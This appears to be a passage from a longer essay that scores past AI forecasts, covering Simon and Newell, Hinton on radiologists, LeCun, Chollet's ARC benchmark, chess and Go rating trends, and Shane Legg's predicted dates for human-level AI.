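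## Forecasts from ideas about what intelligence requires

Like Yudkowsky, people who build AI systems often forecast from a view of what a technique can or cannot learn. Most of these forecasts either rule a technique out or rule it in.

### The requirement argument and the existence argument

A *requirement argument* concludes that a kind of system will not do a task because the task requires an ability the system lacks. A famous early example concerns *neural networks*, programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with one layer of adjustable connections cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Many researchers took this as evidence against neural networks in general. But the proof did not cover networks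 with more layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to those networks would be "sterile". One extra layer is enough to compute the two-input function, and by the mid-1980s researchers had a practical way to train networks with more layers.

Either premise can fail. X may not need Y, as the forecaster may have assumed that the way people do X is the only way. Champion-level chess seemed to need human judgement until Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. K may also acquire Y. The premise describes the systems that exist when the forecast is made, but the conclusion covers all later ones, so the conclusion follows only if more size, data or training could never supply the ability. A mathematical proof can show that, but only for K exactly as the proof defines it. Without a proof, a lot depends on how the forecaster defines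 K, because the forecaster can always reply that a system that succeeded belongs to a new kind.

An *existence argument* is used to show that a technique can work: the brain does X by learning in a network, so an artificial network can do X too. Erdil gives a quantitative version, using the brain as proof that certain amounts of compute and data are enough. The premise that the brain does X is safe for anything people can do. The premise that it does X by learning is only partly true, because evolution shaped the brain before any learning began, so the brain shows that learning plus inherited structure is enough. Another, unstated premise is that artificial networks resemble real ones in whatever respects matter. Artificial units are much simpler than neurons, and few neuroscientists believe that the brain uses the same learning procedure.

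Even if all the premises hold, the argument shows only that some network can do X, not which network or how long people will take to find it. It also doesn't settle which feature of human thought to copy. People are proof that networks of neurons can solve problems, but they are equally proof that working step by step with symbols and rules of thumb can. The first large forecasts in AI came from builders who copied the rules of thumb.

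### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), an address that Herbert Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America in November 1957, distinguished well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. A well-structured problem has a numerical goal and a known method of calculation, and an ill-structured one lacks these. For instance, no algorithm produces the wording of an executive's sick-leave policy. Simon and his co-author Allen Newell thought that people solve ill-structured problems with *heuristics*, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer, and that computers could now use heuristics too.

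Their main evidence was a program they had written with J. C. Shaw that discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. They also mentioned a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. Simon warned that such examples were "still very few". Their reasoning reverses a requirement argument: the tasks need Y and computers now have Y, so computers will do the tasks. The conclusion doesn't follow if the tasks also need something else.

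Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions. They were that within ten years a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The fourth, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in full, was that most theories in psychology would be computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

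By 1967 none of this had clearly happened. Chess took 40 years. The date for mathematics depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. If that result is too minor, the prediction took nearly 70 years to come true. By 2026 AI systems were settling well-known open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture in the mathematics of networks, which GPT-5.6 Sol solved, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

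The prediction about music is hard to score, because Simon reported in the same speech that "a competent judge" already found the Illinois computer's music interesting. Simon's use of "most" made the prediction about psychology false, though computer models did become a normal tool in the field.

Simon and Newell had a theory of how problem solving works, but their ten-year forecast did not come from it. Simon based the figure on recent results and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", an impression formed from a handful of programs. Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later wrote chess programs at Simon's university, had read about the program behind the chess prediction, and he laughed. He recalls in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* that the program had never played a tournament game and that he saw nothing in it resembling even master-level play.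 He based his judgment on how far the program was from the goal, not on a rival theory of intelligence.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print within months. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) quotes his ironic advice to anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." The advice is a sound way to protect a reputation, since a single success refutes a claim that something is impossible. Simon and Newell answered Bellman's charges that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist in *Letter to the Editor---Reply* (1958).

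Simon never recanted his 1957 predictions. In an email exchange the year after Deep Blue's victory (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. This is indefensible as a judgment of the dates he gave, but it makes more sense given what he used to tell Berliner, that science needs such predictions because they motivate a field to pursue important goals. Listeners in 1957 had no way to tell whether they were hearing his best estimate or a forecast made partly to rally researchers.

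### Hinton's bet on neural networks, and his forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, began work on neural networks as a doctoral student in Edinburgh in the early 1970s, after *Perceptrons* had put most people off them. His reason was essentially the existence argument. The brain learns by changing the strengths of its connections, so some procedure for changing them must be able to produce intelligence.

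In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that *backpropagation* could train networks with several layers. The procedure works backwards from the output error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. It was the right method, but for most tasks it lost to its rivals for another quarter of a century. The breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered their network, AlexNet, in an image-recognition contest. AlexNet's top five guesses missed the correct label on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

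In later talks, Hinton attributed the delay to labelled datasets that were thousands of times too small, computers that were millions of times too slow, and some poor technical choices by researchers. So he had been right about the approach for forty years without knowing how much compute and data it needed. Moravec had estimated in 1976 that computers were a million times too slow, but he had no learning method to go with the estimate.

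The success supports the existence argument, though not every step of it. By 2023 Hinton suspected that backpropagation in digital networks might be a better way to learn than whatever the brain does. If he is right, artificial networks work partly for reasons that don't apply to the brain, and their resemblance to the brain was a useful guide but does not fully explain why they work.

Hinton's best-known forecast with a date was about medicine. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Much as Simon and Newell had, he reasoned from what the task requires. Reading scans takes experience with images, and networks can get far more of it than any doctor.

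He was largely right about the direction and route of progress. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 29% more cancers than standard double reading by radiologists and cut the reading workload by 44%. But radiologists were still involved, so the trial doesn't show that a network alone does better than they do.

Hinton's conclusion about training radiologists was wrong. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American radiology residencies had offered a record 1,208 places that year. Average pay was $520,000, about 48% higher than in 2015. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

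Much of the reason is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to do and take legal responsibility for the result. In one study that Mousa cites, interpreting images took a little over a third of their time. Quicker reading can also lead hospitals to order more scans. Hinton knew a great deal about whether a network could learn to classify an image, but his expertise covered little of the rest. The ten-year limit passed in November 2026, and hospitals that had followed his advice in 2016 would have been short of radiologists well before then.

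### LeCun's table

In January 2022 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a machine trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. LeCun believed no text in the world explains this because it is so obvious. He said a text-only machine would not learn it however powerful it became, and gave the imaginary "GPT-5000" as an example.

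ChatGPT came out that November and could answer questions of this sort. OpenAI had trained the underlying model on text. The interview itself probably did not put the answer into the training data, because the model's knowledge largely stopped in September 2021, four months before LeCun spoke.

His mistake was in the second premise. Perhaps nobody had written down the general rule, but people often write about a jolted table that spills the coffee, or a waiter who crosses a room with six glasses on a tray. A model predicts the next word of such passages better if it somehow keeps track of what moves with what. Many sentences can together imply a fact that none of them states, and a larger model with more text can learn facts that are implied more weakly. LeCun underestimated what a model could learn from text because he considered only what is stated explicitly.

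In LeCun's defence, answering a question about a table isn't the same as understanding one. A robot that has to push a real table needs to predict friction, tipping and the exact motion of the object, and a correct sentence doesn't show that a system can do this. His broader claim, that language models cannot reach human level without a better model of the physical world, could still be true without this example. But he chose the example himself as something a text-trained system would never learn, and that prediction failed in less than a year. This should somewhat lower confidence in the intuition behind the broader claim.

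### Chollet and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning software Keras, made a more careful argument about what intelligence requires in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. On this definition, skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He argued that deep learning gave mostly *local generalization*, the ability to handle new examples of a familiar task after training on a dense sample of it. People also have *broad generalization*, the ability to handle situations that neither they nor their teachers foresaw.

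Chollet built a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test the difference. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with a rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and produce the exact output for a new grid in at most three tries. The rules draw on things that people understand very early in life, such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC had 400 training puzzles and 600 evaluation puzzles, 200 of which were private, and every puzzle was different. A group of three clever people could solve them all.

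He judged that no machine learning technique of the day, including deep learning, looked able to solve ARC. He expected a solution to come from *program synthesis*, in which a computer searches for a short program that turns the inputs into the outputs. Researchers would first have to write a programming language with basic human concepts built in, a step he considered critical to progress towards general AI. Earlier that year, the AI researcher Richard Sutton had argued that general methods that use more compute tend to outperform methods with built-in human knowledge in the long run.

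Chollet also forecast that people would be able to teach a human-level ARC solver a wide range of everyday tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called these claims highly speculative and compared them to Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad mental abilities.

For several years the forecast looked very accurate. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In June 2024 Chollet helped launch a million-dollar prize for a solution. He argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Francois Chollet* (2024) that when developers scale up a language model's store of memorised programs, "you are not increasing the intelligence of the system one bit".

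Six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which Chollet's 2019 rules allowed. Chollet accepted the result at once, saying, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison 2024).

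Whether o3 refuted Chollet depends on what K includes. If K is a language model trained only to predict text, he was right, because four years of scaling had gained five points. If K is deep learning, it acquired the ability he said it lacked, since o3 is still a neural network trained by gradient descent. His organisation prefers to treat reasoning systems as separate from such language models, and ARC Prize (2025) ranks them as a new technology as important as language models were. That view is defensible, but Chollet's 2019 text names deep learning and makes no exception for later versions of it. He did write "existing", however, and no system that existed in 2019 solved ARC.

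ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, lasted less time than the original test. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, both were effectively saturated a year later, largely because developers had built better software around the models. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game and that the best AI systems scored below 1%. In May GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, the higher of the two scores in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

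Part of that deficit came from the *harness*, the software that passes each move to the model and stores its notes. In July, when the best official score was still 7.78%, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached about 99% on the public games with unchanged models, as reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness had the models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. OpenAI tripled its own score by letting GPT-5.6 keep its reasoning from move to move and compress long histories.

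By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The ARC Prize team had expected people to keep their lead on this measure, and its forecast held for about six months. People still learn far more cheaply. The team estimates that a brain uses well under a cent of electricity per game, while Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 in total.

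*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results as of early December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's harness, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%. On the private ARC-AGI-2 test, four teams in the offline competition passed 85%, and the winning score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

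Chollet's first premise, that the puzzles need broad generalization, is also somewhat doubtful. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Few people would say such a small model has much general intelligence, so at least some of the puzzles can probably be solved with narrower skills. Chollet warned in 2019 that unintelligent shortcuts might exist. *PotARCin* (2026) looks for them in the original ARC by testing whether a model that solves a puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related ones.

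Chollet's critics usually give too little credit to the route he expected. He was right that programs would be useful. The harness that Zeng and colleagues built makes models write and test programs, which is close to program synthesis. Astra invented its own compact notation for objects, rules and plans while it played. Chollet had thought researchers would have to supply such concepts by writing a special language by hand, but the network made up the language as it needed it.

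### Whether the right route ever gave a date

The verdicts below score each forecast on the four parts separately.

| Forecast | Direction | Route | Date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Right in the end on chess and theorems | Mostly wrong: heuristics written by hand were not enough | Ten years; chess took 40 | Wrong about psychology |
| Hinton on neural networks, from the 1970s | Right | Right | None for decades | None |
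| Hinton on radiologists, 2016 | Largely right for reading scans | Right | Five years was too early | Wrong about the need for radiologists |
| LeCun's table, 2022 | Wrong | Wrong on the example, open on human-level AI | "Never"; it took under a year | None |
| Chollet on ARC, 2019 | Right about the techniques of 2019 | Half right | None | Unproven |

Being right about which approach would work did not help any of these forecasters predict dates accurately. Hinton is the clearest example because he had been right about the approach for at least as long as anyone else in the table. He based his five-year forecast for radiology on a sense that neural networks were improving quickly, much as Simon had based his ten-year forecast on a sense of how fast research was moving.

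A correct view of what AI systems lack gives a conditional forecast. Someone who believed in 2020 that ARC needed a system able to adapt to each new puzzle as it worked could have predicted very slow progress until such a system existed and fast progress afterwards, which is roughly what happened. A straight line through the scores would have done much worse. Scores rose from 0% to 5% in four years, or 1.25 points a year, and at that rate models would have reached 75.7% in about 2080. A straight line is a crude choice for a test score, but with two points near zero, no other curve had much better support. Someone who believed adaptation was needed would still not have known whether such a system would arrive in 2024 or 2034.

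A forecaster can date the arrival of AI that depends on a missing ingredient only by linking that ingredient to something that grows at a known rate. Moravec and Cotra both did this with compute, but an idea that nobody has had yet has no growth rate. Hinton did not make this calculation in advance even for neural networks, where compute and data turned out to be most of what was missing. When he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he said he had previously thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

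## Chess and Go, where both methods were tried

Chess programmers, unlike Hinton, had a measured link between the speed of their machines and the quality of the results. Go programmers also had a rising curve, but it was a much poorer guide. Both games have numerical ratings and a clear goal, beating the best human player, so forecasts about them are easier to score than most.

### What a chess program gains from speed

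Chess players have *Elo ratings*, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the share of points the stronger player will score. A player rated 100 points higher should win 64% of the time, according to CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. An average tournament player is rated about 1500, and a national master at least 2200.

A chess program tries its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It then scores the final positions with a formula, largely by counting pieces, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. One move by one player is a *ply*. A typical position has about 38 legal moves, so looking one ply further means examining about 38 times as many positions. *Alpha-beta pruning*, which drops a move as soon as the program finds a reply that refutes it, cuts the factor to about six.

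Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, measured how much an extra ply of search improved its play. In the late 1970s he had Belle play twenty-game matches against a copy that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. By the Elo formula, those scores imply rating gaps of about 240 and 170 points. A second round of matches covered depths from four to nine plies. The rule of thumb from this period was 100 points for each doubling of speed, or about 250 points per ply, though Thompson found that the gains shrank once ratings passed about 2000.

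Matches between copies of one program probably exaggerate the gains from deeper search, because the deeper copy searches everything the shallower one does and a little more. A human opponent may notice things that both copies would miss.

Thompson used these results for what he later called "some really fake-y back of the envelope calculations", which suggested that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title, though it might not win. He made the calculations in the early 1980s but described them in a 2005 interview, so he may have remembered them as more accurate than they were. If he remembered correctly, the forecast was excellent, because the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 searched about 12 plies.

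### The projection for 1992

The best-documented forecast from this curve came from a team at Carnegie Mellon University. Their machine, Deep Thought, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, ten months after Kasparov said "No way" when asked whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) explained why the team expected to beat Kasparov too.

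Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and played at a rating of about 2600. Its successor, which three of the four team members were designing at IBM, would examine a billion, about 1,300 times as many. Since each extra ply takes six times the work, the new machine could search four plies deeper. The team estimated that each ply added 200 rating points, so the machine would gain 800 points and reach 3400, 500 above Kasparov's best rating. They believed that speed alone would make it a serious challenger, and that other planned improvements would let it win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

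Pierre Nolot, who commented on the article for its French edition, asked why the team predicted only a serious challenge to Kasparov when a player rated 3400 would beat him in almost every game. Jean Marc Alliot (1990) passed this question on to an internet newsgroup in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American*. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's main designer, replied in the newsgroup that the 3400 figure was "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it. The team expected the machine to improve, but by less than the curve implied.

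Kasparov accepted that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat ordinary grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!" He thought the best players could prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses.

The new machine, Deep Blue, did not play Kasparov until 1996 because a team of three had been too small for the original schedule. The match was level after four games, and then Kasparov worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, concluded, "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice." For the rematch, the team put as much chess knowledge as they could onto the chips. More work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but they spent the time on chess knowledge instead. They also made the weights in the scoring formula adjustable and changed them between games. Deep Blue won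 the 1997 match by 3.5 to 2.5.

The curve overestimated Deep Blue's rating by some 250 points, even though the machine also benefited from added chess knowledge. Deep Blue averaged 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the planned speed but about 270 times Deep Thought's. That speedup gives 3.1 extra plies, which at 200 points each implies a rating of about 3220. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 points. Taking Kasparov's rating as 2900, as the team had, Deep Blue played at about 2960. Six games are a very small sample, but the error is in the direction that Thompson's results suggested. Before the match, other programmers had read those results as implying only about 40 points for each doubling of speed above 2500. Eight doublings at that rate raise Deep Thought's 2600 to about 2920, much closer to Deep Blue's performance in the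 match.

The 1992 date failed mainly because the hardware was late. A cruder method, drawing a straight line through past ratings, would have done better. Belle passed 2200 in 1983 and Deep Thought had reached 2552 by the summer of 1990, a gain of 50 points a year. At that rate, a machine would reach Kasparov's 2900 in 1997. The exact year is partly luck, since a line through two earlier programs, rated about 1500 in 1966 and 2000 in 1979, reaches 2900 in about 2002. But past ratings already reflect the usual delays in building machines, while the team assumed that the next machine would arrive on time.

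### Forecasts that required understanding

Hsu and colleagues divide early chess programmers into an emulation camp, who thought programs should play as people do, and an engineering camp, who thought that what works for people might not suit computers. The emulation camp dominated while computer chess was mostly theory, and Simon and Newell made their failed ten-year prediction in that period. The engineering camp took over in the 1970s, once it was clear that search depth predicted a program's strength.

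Outside chess programming, the belief that top-level chess needs human-like thought lasted longer. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that only a program with general intelligence could ever beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might answer an invitation to play with "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, quotes the passage and says it seemed far-fetched to him even at the time. Hofstadter admitted in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong".

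This was a requirement argument, and Deep Blue's win showed that its first premise was false. Hofstadter also gave no way to tell how close programs were to winning. The best machines rose from expert to grandmaster level between 1979 and 1990, but his view would not have changed until one of them won.

Kasparov was closer to the truth. He was wrong that human imagination must win, but his claim about preparing for a machine's weaknesses described the end of the 1996 match quite accurately. The curve did not reflect this, because a rating averages results over many opponents, most of whom have no time to study one machine. In 1984 the master David Levy had beaten Cray Blitz, a program about as strong as he was, 4–0 by preparing for its weaknesses. By 1997 the builders had reduced this problem, so knowledge of how the programs failed helped make the forecast from speed come true.

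### Go programs before 2015

The chess method fails in Go. A player on the 19-by-19 board may have more than 250 possible moves, so the number of possible continuations grows far faster than in chess. The more serious problem is scoring the positions where the search stops. Chess programs can count pieces, but a Go stone's value depends on the stones around it and on which groups will survive. After Deep Blue's win, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go fan who did not build game-playing programs, told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* quotes his remark.

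Around 2005 programmers found a way to choose moves without scoring positions. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains the method, called *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, and repeats this many times. If random play after move A wins 73% of the time and after move B 54%, A is probably better. The program records the results in a tree of moves and spends more of its simulations on the branches that are doing well. It then picks the move with the most wins rather than the highest win rate, because 65,000 wins out of 100,000 is more reliable evidence than 7 out of 10.

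Go programs improved very quickly at first. In 2009 Fuego beat a leading professional on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, the program Crazy Stone beat a top professional after starting with four extra stones in place. By 2014 progress had slowed. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose university had contributed to Fuego, thought programs would "eventually" match the best players but gave no date.

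Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told Alan Levinovitz of *Wired* in May 2014 that a machine might need about ten years to win without a handicap, adding that he did not like making predictions. Levinovitz had met him at that year's computer Go tournament, according to American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014). Coulom's estimate was a practitioner's judgment, but it can be compared with the trend. Over the long run, programs had gained about one stone a year, a rate that would close a four-stone gap in about 2018. Ten years implies less than half that pace, which is reasonable for someone who had just watched several slow years.

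In 2007, Hsu tried to transfer his chess method to Go, predicting that a champion-level Go machine was possible within ten years by essentially brute force. *Cracking Go*, a post by prostoalex on the technology site Slashdot, quotes his gut feeling that a trillion positions a second would be enough.

### AlphaGo

In December 2014, seven months after Coulom's interview, two groups published neural networks that predicted expert moves. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey at the University of Edinburgh trained a network on records of strong players' games, and it picked the expert's move about 44% of the time. A group that included Chris Maddison, David Silver and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever reached 55%, about the accuracy of a strong amateur. Their network beat an older program, GNU Go, in 97% of games without looking ahead.

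These networks could identify moves worth considering, an ability Monte Carlo programs had lacked. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, combined such networks with Monte Carlo search in AlphaGo. One network, trained first on expert games and then by playing against versions of itself, suggested promising moves. Another learned to estimate, from the position alone, who would win. Because its tree search used both networks, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had with brute force.

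In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in January 2016 in *AlphaGo* and wrote that experts had expected a win over a top professional to take at least another ten years. "It happened faster than I thought," Coulom told *Wired* (reprinted by Angela Guess). David Fotland, who also wrote a Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

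Coulom's date was about eight years too late, and extrapolating at one stone a year gave a date about two years too late. Hardware accounts for part of the error. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, far more than most Go programmers could afford. Technique accounts for more of it. The trend up to 2014 reflected how fast a small number of researchers and hobbyists could improve hand-written programs and, later, random simulations. It contained no information about neural networks, which had been improving rapidly at image recognition since AlexNet in 2012.

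Hsu's 2007 forecast should be scored separately on date and method. A machine did beat the best Go players within ten years, but it did so by examining fewer positions and judging them better. Scoring only the date would wrongly credit brute force with the win.

Builders' views on what Go required also changed. In 1990 Schaeffer expected the game to need a more knowledge-based approach than chess. In 2014 he and his co-authors were celebrating "the triumph of ignorance", because programs with almost no knowledge were beating the ones that had it. AlphaGo then used knowledge again, but learned it from games. Schaeffer's 1990 view of what a Go program needed turned out to be right, but nobody at the time knew how to provide it.

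### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in September 2021, as part of a longer dispute over whether advanced AI will arrive abruptly. Yudkowsky expects large jumps and thought AlphaGo had surprised people who expect smooth progress. Christiano expects fairly steady improvement and denied that AlphaGo was much of a surprise for his view.

Christiano based his case on the long-run rate of progress, one stone a year. In 2012 the best programs had reached about fourth or fifth dan, a strong amateur rank. About four years later, by DeepMind's measurements, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger. About one of those stones came from using more hardware during play, so progress was otherwise close to the usual rate. The best humans were another one or two stones stronger. Christiano thought DeepMind had merely found an expert with a bad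 forecast to quote.

We can test the claim with his figures. He took a stone as 230 Elo points and the old rate of progress as about 200 points a year. At that rate, a gain of five to seven stones takes roughly six to eight years, so the trend from 2012 would have reached the best humans between 2018 and 2020. AlphaGo did it in March 2016, two to four years earlier. That error is small compared with Coulom's, but not trivial for a forecast of six to eight years.

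Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano had picked a convenient unit. He thought Elo was the obvious measure, and that professional ranks might be closer together in stones than in Elo. He also thought the jump from fifth-dan amateur to the top professional rank in four years was enormous, and doubted that the 2012 programs had been that strong. Christiano replied that "stone" was only his name for a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

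The second answer is good, since a graph from 2014 can't have been chosen in hindsight. But the first answer led Christiano to redo his calculation in Elo, and the result weakened his case. He had first estimated that AlphaGo's 2017 successor, which learned without human games, was about six years ahead of the trend. In Elo it was some 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, or sixteen years of normal progress in about five. After adjusting for hardware and for the way self-play exaggerates gaps, he guessed that it was about ten years ahead.

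So each had a point, but about different events. The win over Lee Sedol came somewhat earlier than the existing trend predicted, and the programs of the following eighteen months went far beyond it. The trend was reasonably successful at forecasting when machines would pass humans, but badly wrong about how fast they would improve afterwards.

Yudkowsky also complained more generally that people can always find some measure that looks smooth after the fact, which doesn't help them choose one beforehand. Christiano replied that this should be easy to test, because if smooth trends break as often as Yudkowsky believes, the two of them should disagree about many current trends and could bet on them. They struggled to agree on such bets, though they later recorded different forecasts for AI at the mathematical olympiad. The Go case supports Yudkowsky's complaint in one respect, since the stone-a-year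 graph was available and the people who knew the programs best still gave later dates.

### Why the chess curve held

A change in technique doesn't always break a trend, and chess is an example. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaZero, a more general version of its Go program, to play chess. It won 28 games and drew 72 in its published match against Stockfish, then one of the best conventional programs. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, whereas a closely related method had produced a gain of thousands of points in Go.

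Christiano's explanation was that few people had worked on Go programs, which left a lot of improvement for a well-funded team to find. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016) puts DeepMind's team at 20 people. By 2017, chess programmers had spent sixty years on their game, with help from companies such as IBM and, later, a large community of volunteers. Christiano's explanation fits both games, but two cases can't rule out other explanations. Learned judgment may help more in Go, where nobody had managed to write a good scoring formula, than in chess, where counting pieces already works well.

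Even in chess, the rating gain from doubling a computer's speed kept shrinking. The old rule was 100 points per doubling, but the gain had fallen to about 50 by 2004 and 30 by 2014, according to *the new chess world champion* (2014), a post on a computer science blog. Ratings still rose. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives the best program a rating of 3558 on the Swedish computer chess list in July 2020. Ratings grew steadily because several inputs improved together, including chip speed and search, and a forecaster who projected from speed alone would have had to keep revising the number of points gained per doubling.

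A forecaster can put some trust in a trend when the people driving it already spend about as much as anyone is likely to, and when the next few steps need more of the same methods. Chess in 1990 met the second condition fairly well, since IBM planned a faster version of a machine that already worked. The direction of progress was therefore predictable, even though the date slipped. Go in 2014 met neither condition, since Google bought DeepMind in January and the move-prediction papers came out in December. By the end of the year, anyone following both events could have treated the trend as giving the latest likely date for a win over the best humans, but could not have predicted from either event that the win would come in 2016.

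## Builders who bet on scale

Progress in Go outpaced the forecasts because few people who followed the game were watching how fast neural networks were improving at other tasks. Some builders were watching, and they thought the reason was that networks get better with more parameters, data and compute. Hinton had backed neural networks for decades without predicting when they would succeed. Some later builders made the same bet, but used a compute curve like Moravec's to estimate when.

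### Legg's date

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has predicted nearly the same arrival date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) since about 1999. By AGI he means a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically can. He set out his reasoning in the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009).

Legg plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, using scores on LINPACK, a standard test of how quickly a machine solves systems of linear equations. Extending the line gave about 10^18 FLOP per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. The 2020 figure was slightly optimistic. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest machine that year, reached about 4.4×10^17, and America's Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. Legg concluded that compute would probably stop being the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms.

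He thought neuroscience had already supplied part of the answer. Experiments suggested that the brain learns from reward by something like *temporal-difference learning*, in which a system continually predicts future reward and corrects its prediction when events turn out better or worse than expected. Experts told him they would understand this part of the brain within ten years. The cortex, which handles perception and much of thought, was "the really tough nut", and he did not expect neuroscientists to help much with it for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce a substitute for it, models that learn layered patterns unfolding in time. His candidates included *deep belief networks*, stacks of simple networks that learn one layer at a time.

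In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 interview, Patel quotes Legg's forecast from the end of 2011 and records a new one. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* gives his position in December 2025.

| When Legg gave it | Forecast for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| End of 2009 | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028, 90% chance between 2018 and 2036 |
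| 2011, in an interview | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| End of 2011 | Log-normal distribution with mean 2028 and mode (most likely year) 2025 |
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 |
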